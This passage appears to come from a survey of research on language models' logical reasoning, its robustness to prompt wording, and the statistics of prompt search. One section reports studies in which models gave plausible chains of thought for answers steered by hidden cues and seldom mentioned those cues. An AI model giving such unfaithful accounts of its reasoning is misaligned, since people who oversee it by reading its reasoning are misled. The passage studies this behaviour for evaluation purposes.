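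von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the models' own reasoning instead. They took correct chains from nine open-weight reasoning models, cut each chain at one of five points, changed the last remaining step, and let the same model continue eight times. A model passed if at least five continuations reached the right answer. The changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. On mathematics, science and logic problems alike, most models passed nearly every time, although early changes did more damage than late ones. The two strongest stayed above 99 percent accuracy even after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between them.

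Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." These expressions made up about 15 percent of sentences in unaltered chains and became more frequent just after a change. Having another model paraphrase the chain so far preserved the content but removed most of the doubt, and it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Adding "Wait" after a planted wrong step raised the pass rate on logic problems by less than one point, probably because the models were already recovering from most of those errors.

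These results are fairly good evidence against the simple multiplication argument for reasoning models, but they probably overstate how often models repair their own errors. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, and had a different model write the wrong steps. A model that has misread a rule may well misread it again when it checks its work.

### The dispute over long puzzles

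The best-known argument about long chains of reasoning began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles that they could make gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

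Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason through such problems.

Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed a Claude model as co-author. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three cannot carry six or more pairs across under the rules, yet the test marked models wrong for not solving them. The largest Hanoi puzzles also needed more output than the models could produce. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or about 164,000 tokens at five tokens a move, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves,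 models wrote a correct one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program is a textbook example and writing it doesn't require tracking the disks.

A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly supports both sides. When tested only on solvable river crossings, models handled more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still began to fail at around eight disks. Eight disks take only 255 moves, so the output limit can't be the whole explanation.

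Accuracy can fall suddenly without a sudden loss of ability, however, because small error rates compound over many moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, so a model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would finish without an error about 36 percent of the time. With eight disks it would succeed 77 percent of the time, and with twelve less than 2 percent. The original result is therefore good evidence that those models made errors in long procedures, but not that they couldn't reason. Those models are also well behind current ones.

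### Premise order and wording

The order of the premises makes no difference to what follows from them, but it can change what a model concludes. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, wrote problems with facts, rules such as "If A then B", and a conclusion that always followed. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole proof was valid. To describe an order, they compared every pair of rules with the order in which the proof uses them:

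$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in proof order} - \text{pairs in reverse order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A value of 1 means proof order, −1 means the exact reverse, and 0 means the two orders have no overall relation. The table gives percentages for problems with twelve rules, all of which are needed.

| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo, correct | GPT-4-turbo, invented a fact | PaLM 2-L, correct | PaLM 2-L, invented a fact |
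|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof order (τ = 1) | 96.5 | 1.5 | 88.0 | 8.5 |
| Mixed (τ = 0) | 82.0 | 10.0 | 65.5 | 21.5 |
| Reversed (τ = −1) | 84.0 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 30.0 |

The invented facts suggest that the error arises because models tend to use the rules in the order in which they appear. Suppose the prompt gives "If B then C" before "If A then B", and the only fact is A. A model that starts with the first rule needs B, which it hasn't derived yet, and may write that B is true. B does follow from A and the second rule, so the reader has to notice that the model stated it too early.

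The team also reordered sentences in 220 GSM8K problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 85.0 percent. That drop is larger than a typical reordering would cause, because the team used a program to look for orders on which a model failed.

Newer models seem to have more trouble with wording. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described queues of 4 to 1,024 people with sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked which of the two end people was in front. Shuffling the sentences again changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but both orders were random, so this doesn't test the advantage of proof order. Rewriting all the sentences in the form "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

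GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions of a question 79.2 percent of the time without reasoning and 99.4 percent of the time with high reasoning effort. In a separate test with a queue of 2,048 people, its accuracy at high effort was still only 65.0 percent on one version, compared with 94.0 percent on the other. The sentences in that test also differed in other ways, so the length of the queue may not have caused the gap. A single sentence about Amy shows which end of the queue she is at, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model followed the chain.

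Average accuracy can hide this kind of instability. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0 percent on the original questions and 72.0 percent on the rewritten ones, but in about a third of the pairs it got only one of the two versions right.

### Missed contradictions

A model can follow a chain of rules to its end and overlook a premise that contradicts one of the steps. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open-weight models for this error in three phases. Every question offered "True", "False" and "Indeterminate" as answers.

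| Phase | What the model gets | Answer counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Long chains | 1 to 128 rules that lead from a fact to the conclusion | True |
| Distraction | Four such rules among 1 to 128 irrelevant ones | True |
| Contradiction | Five such rules, irrelevant ones, and a premise that denies the second conclusion in the chain | Indeterminate |

With 128 rules, 14 of the 16 models answered at least 95 percent of the long-chain questions correctly. Irrelevant rules lowered some scores, one of them to 65 percent. On questions with a contradiction, the seven instruction-tuned models, which answered without a long reasoning phase, scored essentially zero. Six of them never chose "Indeterminate", and the seventh chose it once in 320 trials. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5 and 72.5 percent on these questions.

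The contrast is less informative than it looks, because "True" is the right answer to every question in the first two phases. A model that always answered "True" would score 100 percent in those phases and zero in the third, and the instruction-tuned models came close to that pattern. They were also limited to 128 output tokens, too few to write out 128 steps, so their perfect scores on long chains may not reflect any step-by-step deduction.

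The prompt also never told the models what to answer when premises conflict, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so "True" is a defensible answer. A model might also notice the conflict and decide that the question was only about the chain. Models rarely gave the expected answer, but their low scores don't measure how often they missed the contradiction. Reading the chains of thought would help to identify those cases, at least for the models that wrote any.

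*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by asking directly whether a set of statements can all be true together. The statements in its contradictory sets form a loop. For example, "If A then B" and "If B then not A" show that A can't be true, while "If not A then C" and "If C then A" show that A can't be false. The solver has to follow both halves of the loop to find the contradiction.

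Qwen3-Next recognized every contradictory set of about five statements and 76.7 percent of those with about 100. Over the same range, GPT-OSS's rate fell from 91.7 to 40.0 percent, and the rates of two Phi reasoning models fell to zero. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters did badly at every set size. With about ten statements, it recognized 1.7 percent of the contradictory sets but all the consistent sets in one comparison group, so it was probably answering "consistent" almost regardless of the question. These results are better evidence that models overlook contradictions, and that long loops make this worse even for models trained to reason.

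### Human-like fallacies

People find some invalid steps tempting too. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because the second possibility may be the true one, and Sally can hold a king in that case too. Yet about 60 percent of people in one experiment accepted that conclusion.

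According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people treat the first premise as a question and the second as its answer. Sally's king matches the first possibility, so people drop the other possibility too early. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a program based on this theory to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. They put the problems into stories about invented substances or creatures and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed.

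On average, 40.6 percent of the conclusions were valid, although a conclusion that only repeated a premise would have counted as valid. Models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers, were no more accurate. A larger share of their errors matched the predicted fallacies, though the correlation was modest, at 0.36. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023) had earlier found that such fallacies rose from 18 percent of judgments in GPT-3 to 34 percent in GPT-4.

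All the test problems were traps, the prompt asked for a succinct answer, and the newest models tested, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. One model gave valid conclusions 91.7 percent of the time, so the traps were avoidable. The results therefore don't establish that better models reason increasingly like careless people.

Reversing the order of the premises turned many of the fallacies into valid answers, including 68 percent of GPT-4.5's and half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The theory predicts this, because someone who hears about Sally's king first has no possibilities to drop yet. In a chain of thought, the error usually appears just after a premise containing "or", when the model mentions one alternative and never returns to the other.

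### When the stated reasoning did not produce the answer

Unlike the errors so far, which appear somewhere in the text, a chain can also omit the reason for an answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a particular answer. In one version, the correct option in every solved example was "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 points when the cue pointed to a wrong answer. The models wrote plausible arguments for the answers they had been led to and almost never mentioned the cue.

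Anthropic applied the same idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked each question with and without a hint and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a long, careful-looking argument does not guarantee that the chain includes what influenced the answer.

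Such reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found arguments made up after the fact in 7 to 13 percent of cases on realistic prompts, depending on the model.

Researchers can change a reasoning step to test whether it affected the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a design that corrupts one step and deletes everything after it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts the results by whether the model ignores the change, corrects it or follows it to a wrong answer. If the model ignores the change, the original step may have had little effect on the answer.

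The test can mislead if the altered chain still states the original conclusion. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain mostly copies the answer written there. If so, changing a step but leaving "The answer is knave" at the end would have little effect on the model's answer, even if the model had relied on that step when it first wrote the chain.

Correcting a model's stated argument may not correct its answer. If the model chose "(A)" because the answer to every example was "(A)", it can generate another argument for "(A)".

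### Weak self-checking

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that asking a model to check its own chain for errors often made its answers less accurate. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one round of review and to 89.0 after two. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Without those answers, the models changed too many right answers to wrong ones.

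Finding the error seems to have been the main difficulty. Tyen and colleagues, cited by von Recum and colleagues, found that models could often fix a mistake if told where it was, but struggled to find the first one on their own. On the FALLACIES dataset (2023), which covers 232 kinds of fallacy, models of that period also had trouble telling faulty steps from sound ones. The same weakness limits the state evaluator in a tree-of-thought search.

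Newer models are better at this, though not in every case. Von Recum and colleagues repeated Tyen's test, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a chain. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Logical deduction | Shuffled objects | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.7 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned version | 57.2 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 76.8 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
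| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model | 25.0 | 86.8 | 29.2 |
| o3, a reasoning model | 82.7 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

The two versions of Qwen3-30B make the best comparison because they are the same size. The reasoning version did much better on deduction and sorting but hardly better on shuffled objects. R1-Distill-Llama-70B did worse than GPT-4 on deduction, so reasoning training alone doesn't make a model a good checker. Even o3 missed the first error in about one in six deduction chains.

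Huang's result therefore no longer holds for all language models, but it is still a good reason to test a review step before relying on it. The test should count the right answers that the review makes wrong as well as the wrong ones it corrects. A logic solver can check some steps more reliably, if someone can translate them into its language.

### Reading a chain for errors

The reader should start by numbering the premises, then write beside each step the premises and earlier steps it uses. Most of the errors above show up as a gap in those notes.

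| What to check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does every fact come from a premise or an earlier step? | "Kevin is tired", when the premises only state that he is kind |
| Does each rule run in the right direction? | "Carnivores are mammals and Fae is a mammal, so Fae is a carnivore" |
| After an "or", does the chain rule out the other possibility? | "Sally has a king, so Mary has an ace" |
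| Does the chain examine both cases after "suppose"? | "Suppose A is a knight", with no return to A as a knave |
| Has the chain used every premise or shown that it's irrelevant? | Never checking C's statement in the full knights-and-knaves puzzle |
| Before "cannot be determined", has the chain tried every rule that applies? | Stopping at "Fae is a mammal" without using the rule about herbivores |
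| Does the final answer match the last step? | "C is a knave in both cases. The answer is knight." |

The reader should preferably not see the correct answer, because a weak argument looks better when its conclusion is right. For each chain, the reader should record the first error and whether the model later corrected it. Counting every wrong step would count one mistake several times if later steps build on it. A valid step that doesn't help solve the problem belongs in a separate column, because it calls for better planning rather than more careful deduction.

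The experimenter can test for hidden causes that the checklist can't detect, such as a hint or the position of an answer, by removing the hint, rearranging the options or shuffling the premises, and running each version several times. If the answer changes more often between versions than between runs of the same version, something other than the logic is affecting it, even if each chain looks sound.

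## Finding a good prompt and what the search requires

Reordering the premises or rewording the instruction can change what a model concludes, so one way to find a good prompt is to try several wordings and keep the best one. Researchers dispute how much accuracy depends on wording, and therefore how much this search can help. The search also requires enough questions with known answers to distinguish a better prompt from one that scored well by chance.

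### How far wording and format move accuracy

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of few-shot prompts, such as capitalization, spacing, separators and option numbering. They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either the 13B or 70B version of LLaMA-2 led the other by at least 2 points with one layout, a different layout reversed the result about 14 percent of the time.

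Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions themselves. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks with about 5,000 paraphrases. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one small model, Flan-T5-large, by 28 percent on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 percent.

They also checked whether different wordings ranked the models in the same order, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The measure was between 0.27 and 0.54 for simple word tasks, 0.70 for spotting formal fallacies, and 0.74 to 0.82 for three logical deduction tasks from the same benchmark. Rankings on logic tasks were therefore more stable than rankings on word tasks, but they still depended on the wording.

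Both studies used models that are now very old. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Wharton, tested somewhat newer ones in March 2025 and ran each question many more times. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each answered 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times with each of four prompts. The results depended heavily on how many correct runs counted as a pass. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o beat guessing by 21.7 points if a pass required 51 correct runs out of 100, by 11.1 points if it required 90, and by only 5.1 points if it required all 100.

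Two of the prompts differed in tone, with one beginning "Please answer the following question" and the other "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o was right 61 points more often with "Please" on one question and 63 points less often on another. These differences are too large to be luck, since the largest of 198 random differences would be around 20 points. But they cancelled out over the whole test, where GPT-4o showed no significant difference between the two prompts at any threshold.

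Removing the instruction on how to format the answer, by contrast, lowered the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs by 8.6 points but barely changed the share it got right in most runs. The instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent without changing which answer was most common.

### How much of the variation comes from scoring

A prompt can also appear to lower accuracy because it leads the model to write a correct answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the results in two ways. The first was a fixed rule, which for multiple-choice questions took the option the model gave the highest probability, regardless of any written reply. The second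 used another language model as a judge to compare the written reply with the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates with the fixed rule. The standard deviation fell from 28 points with the rule to 0.5 with the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but this is probably a misprint, since 12 templates with such a small standard deviation can't have a range that wide.) The average correlation between rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On competition mathematics, where the fixed rule could recognize equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results, so a good rule can work about as well as a judge.

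This is a strong objection to how the earlier studies measured accuracy, but a weaker one to the claim that wording affects reasoning. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored by the probability of each option, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on the BIG-bench tasks, which include the logic ones. None of the six benchmarks tests formal logic, and on the multiple-choice ones the judge wasn't the only change, because the model could also write a reply, perhaps with some reasoning in it, which scoring by probability doesn't allow.

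Individual answers also changed with the template. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark, and for 27 percent of them the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. On the graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48 percent.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, show both effects in one experiment. They compared two chain-of-thought prompts on 500 ARC-Challenge questions, averaging over four models. One prompt asked for step-by-step thinking but allowed only a letter as output. The other allowed up to four short steps and a separate final line for the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, as scored by the main program and by an alternative program on the same replies.

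| Prompt | Main program | Alternative program |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 57.9 | 72.9 |
| Short steps and a final line | 89.3 | 92.0 |

The second prompt scored 31.4 points higher with the main program but only 19.1 points higher with the alternative. Part of the apparent improvement came from answers that were easier for the program to read, but most of it remained. The scoring method made a larger difference for Phi-4-Reasoning, which got at most 4 percent on GSM8K with strict scoring and 45 to 51 percent when a program searched the whole reply for the answer. The 512-token limit probably contributed, because this model writes long replies.

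Stronger models are still somewhat sensitive to how a question is written. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including LogiQA, without changing the right answers. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typos, extra spaces and similar damage to the words lowered it by 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively. Each of these figures is for the worst change of its kind in a single run, so some of the drop is due to chance. Chain of thought raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 but barely reduced its sensitivity to damaged words, which caused an average drop of 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 without.

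A large difference between two prompts' scores is a reason to read the replies before concluding that one prompt produces better reasoning. If the difference disappears when a person marks the answers, improving the scoring program will help more than improving the prompt.

### The steps of a prompt search

A prompt search has the same four steps whether a person or a program runs it:

1. Fix the model, its settings, the token limit and the scoring rule. Divide the questions with known answers into held-out examples and a final test.
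2. Write the candidate prompts.
3. Run every candidate on the same held-out examples and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Run the chosen prompt and the original prompt on the final test, whose questions played no part in the search.

Most of the work in a manual search is in the second step. *The Prompt Report* (2024) recommends studying the reasoning behind wrong answers and working with someone who knows the subject. For example, if many chains of thought on knights-and-knaves puzzles start from the assumption that the first speaker is honest, one might add "Consider both possibilities for each speaker" to the prompt. This change is more promising than replacing "Please" with "I order" because it addresses a known error.

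An automatic optimizer does much the same thing, but a language model writes the prompts. *GEPA* (2025) describes one that shows the model a few failures, asks it to revise the prompt, and repeats the process with the more successful versions. MIPROv2, an older optimizer, starts with a fixed set of candidate instructions and uses the scores so far to decide which to try next. *GEPA* reports that its optimizer beat MIPROv2 by more than 10 percent. It also beat a form of reinforcement learning by 6 percent on average over six tasks, with as few as one thirty-fifth as many model runs.

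Some evidence suggests that these methods work by trying many prompts rather than by steadily correcting one. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested this on Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth. Accepting every revision did significantly worse than writing five revisions at a time and keeping one only if it scored better on held-out examples. Checking a single revision in the same way gave no significant improvement. The benefit seems to have come more from extra chances to find a good prompt than from rejecting bad ones.

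The held-out examples also need a reasonable mix of right answers. Manik and Wang found that the right answer was "A" for every question selected in their first version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 100 percent on it with one few-shot prompt. After they shuffled the options and corrected the prompt, the model scored 0.6 percent. A prompt search on the first version would have favored any wording that made a model answer "A". A logic set in which every conclusion follows from the premises has the same problem.

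### How luck produces false gains

In the earlier example with 100 questions, the luckiest of twenty equally good prompts looked about nine points better than it was. With 50 held-out examples and the same true accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error of each prompt's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 82 percent, 12 points more than its true accuracy.

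Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it can arise even if the model learns nothing from the held-out examples. It grows with the number of candidate prompts and shrinks as held-out examples are added. The table shows by how many points, on average, the top score among several equally good prompts would exceed their true accuracy.

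| Candidates | 50 examples | 200 examples | 800 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 16.3 | 8.1 | 4.1 |

These figures assume that the prompts' errors are independent, which is rarely true. All the candidates face the same questions, and a set that happens to be easy raises every score. If the correlation between any two prompts' errors is $\rho$, the part of the error that they share doesn't help one candidate beat another, and the overstatement becomes

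$$1.87 \times 6.5 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

points. With $\rho = 0.5$, it is about 8.6 points instead of 12.

Candidates usually do differ in quality, so a search can find a real improvement and exaggerate it at the same time. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula to separate the two. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and $e$ the standard error of each score. The share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is then, on average,

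$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

If $s$ is 4 points and there are 20 candidates and 50 examples, the winner will appear to lead the average candidate by about 14 points, of which about 4 are real. With 200 examples, it will appear to lead by about 10 points, of which about 6 are real. A smaller held-out set therefore tends to select a worse prompt while making its lead look larger.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect by running GEPA with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on two tests of classifying short texts and on GSM8K. They then scored the chosen prompts on 600 untouched questions. The table shows the improvement over the starting prompt, in points, when GEPA had 16 held-out examples.

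| Task | Reported on the 16 examples | Measured on untouched questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (customer requests) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 examples, the two figures differed by at most 3 points. The size of the held-out set had less effect on the actual quality of GEPA's prompts, partly because smaller sets let it try many more candidates for the same cost. A larger set helped MIPROv2 on TREC, where its real improvement was 11.4 points with 256 examples and 5.8 with 16. When the starting prompt was already good, there was little room for improvement. GEPA's reported improvements with 16 examples were then 25 points on both sorting tasks, while the real ones were 1.6 and 4.1.

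Other recent searches had mixed results. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), one optimizer raised the score on HotpotQA from 0.620 to 0.776 during the search but lowered it by 3.2 points on questions not used in the search, while GEPA's improvement on competition mathematics carried over. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used only 24 tasks for its search and improved the score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than it measured during the search. Prompt search is therefore still worth trying, but the risk of a false gain is a good reason not to report the winning score from the search.

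The remedy is the fourth step of the search, which takes fairly little computation. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final prompts on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in loops that had used 16 examples. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but that is still too large to confirm an improvement of a few points, which would take a few hundred questions.

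*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, recommends measuring the original prompt on the final test before the search begins, then running the best prompt found on that test once. In its own searches, improvements of 5 to 7 points on 20 consultations repeatedly failed to appear on 47 others. If the chosen prompt fails the final test and the search resumes, the test questions no longer count as unseen, because they have influenced the choice of prompt.

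### Choosing a prompt without held-out examples

A few-shot prompt may contain only five solved examples, but if someone chose its wording by testing it on hundreds of other questions with known answers, the method needed those hundreds of examples too. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) asked what happens without the extra questions. They call this true few-shot learning, meaning that every choice, including the choice of prompt, has to rely on the few examples provided.

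They tested nine models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had up to 16 candidate prompts and five solved examples. One way to choose between prompts was cross-validation. It leaves out one example, puts the other four in the prompt, and measures how much probability the model gives to the missing answer. After doing this for each example in turn, it chooses the prompt with the lowest value of

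$$-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log p(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{the prompt and the other four examples}),$$

where $x_i$ is a question and $y_i$ its correct answer. The other method, minimum description length, is similar but predicts each answer only from the examples that come before it. Perez and colleagues averaged both over all 120 possible orders of the five examples, so an unlucky order can't explain the results.

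On average, the chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt. They were slightly better than a prompt picked at random, closing only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For example, if the average prompt scored 40 percent and the best scored 50, the chosen one would score about 42 to 44.

That small improvement was also unreliable. For most of the models, cross-validation chose a prompt that beat the average one only about 56 percent of the time. About 27 percent of the time, its choice lowered accuracy by around 13 percent. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent by chance.

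Using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement, and neither did more computation or a preference for prompts with steadier scores. The results were similar on two tests of whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the closest tests to logic in the study. Cross-validation often chose a worse-than-average prompt on these tests, even though there were only three to choose from.

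The best prompt in these comparisons was chosen by its score on the test itself, so some of its lead was probably luck. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) measured this effect after 12 automatic searches. The best candidate in hindsight seemed to score 0.021 higher than the prompt the search had returned, but the advantage vanished when the researchers picked the best candidate on one half of the test and compared the two prompts on the other half. The true shortfall in the 2021 study may therefore have been less than 5 to 7 points. The selection methods still did poorly, because they barely beat the average prompt, which needed no selection.

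The 2021 models were far weaker than current ones and answered without a chain of thought, so the exact figures no longer apply. The difficulty they illustrate is mostly statistical. With five examples, or even 40, chance usually affects each score by more than the difference between two reasonable prompts.

Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers list every prompt they considered, state how they chose among them, and count all the examples that influenced the choice. They also warn against borrowing settings that someone else tuned on the same benchmark. A researcher who copies a prompt from an earlier paper may do no tuning and still benefit from hundreds of answers that the earlier team used to choose it.

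## Experiments in which the prompt cannot be tuned

Experimenters can tune a prompt only if they have questions with known answers and are free to change the wording. In many experiments they lack one or the other, sometimes for good reasons. Whether a fixed prompt makes a model look better or worse at logic depends largely on why they fixed it.

| Setting | Reason for a fixed prompt | Likely effect on apparent logical ability |
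|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with a standard prompt | Every model should get the same test | Too low if the prompt leaves out reasoning, too high if models know the wording from training |
| Comparison with people | Both groups should face the same task | Favors whichever group got more help |
| Spontaneous judgement, or a model standing in for people | An instruction to reason would change the behavior under study | More errors than the model would make if asked to reason |
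| Preregistered or single-run test | Changes made after seeing the results would bias them | Usually below the best prompt, by an unknown amount |
| New problem with no known answer | Nobody can score the candidate prompts | Usually below the best prompt, by an unknown amount |
| Product whose users write the prompts | The developer doesn't choose the wording | Differs from user to user |
| Capability test with a single prompt | The testers have little time or access | Too low |

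### Benchmarks with one standard prompt

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a public leaderboard that typically gives every model the same prompt for each benchmark. Its commonly reported setup is zero-shot and doesn't ask for a chain of thought. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on that setup in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025). They ran six models, all now superseded, on seven benchmarks of science, mathematics, medicine and general reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over models and benchmarks.

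| Prompting method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 60.5 |
| The same instruction in a different layout | 61.4 |
| That layout with a request for step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 |
| Two automatic optimizers (average) | 66.3 |

One of the optimizers was MIPROv2, and the other searched at random for good sets of solved examples. Both chose prompts using held-out examples. This extra work raised scores by 0.1 points over zero-shot chain of thought.

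The paper's main result is an average improvement of about 6 points over the standard prompt. This figure uses each model's best prompt, chosen by its test score, so luck probably accounts for part of the gain. Zero-shot chain of thought alone gained 5.7 points, without any such selection. On these benchmarks, asking for reasoning therefore mattered much more than finding the best prompt. The optimizers helped more on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where MIPROv2 raised Qwen3 4B's score from 75.3 percent with chain of thought to 78.8 percent. None of the benchmarks tests formal logic.

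With each model's best prompt, the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks, but not all of the changes are meaningful. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard exam questions, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with the standard prompt and trailed it by 2.2 with the best prompts, and both differences are within the margin of error. The change on GSM8K is more convincing, with GPT-4o going from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 ahead. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the six models ranked in the same order with the standard prompt and with their best prompts, although the gap between the top two shrank from about 6 points to 3.

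Zero-shot chain of thought helped the smallest model most, raising Qwen3 4B's average by 11.2 points over the standard prompt. It raised o3-mini's average by only 1.8 points. Since o3-mini is a reasoning model, a leaderboard without chain-of-thought prompting partly compares models that reason before answering with models that answer immediately.

A low score with the standard prompt can also have little to do with reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 40.4 percent with HELM's prompt and 55.8 percent with the new layout. Its score stayed at 55.8 percent when it was also asked to reason. Aali and colleagues don't explain why the new layout raised the score, but the increase could be another effect of scoring.

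A standard prompt can also make a model look better than it is. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased the questions in six benchmarks and found that most models did worse, although their ranking changed little. *The Wording Effect* (2026) found that models lost more correct answers than they gained after rephrasing. If the wording made no difference, losses and gains should roughly balance. The models may have seen the original questions in training, but a paraphrase can also be less clear than the original. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than their scores, particularly on an old benchmark.

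To judge a result, readers also need to know whether the model reasoned before answering. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models. Only 21.2 percent of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that without such details, a claim about a model's capabilities describes only one test configuration.

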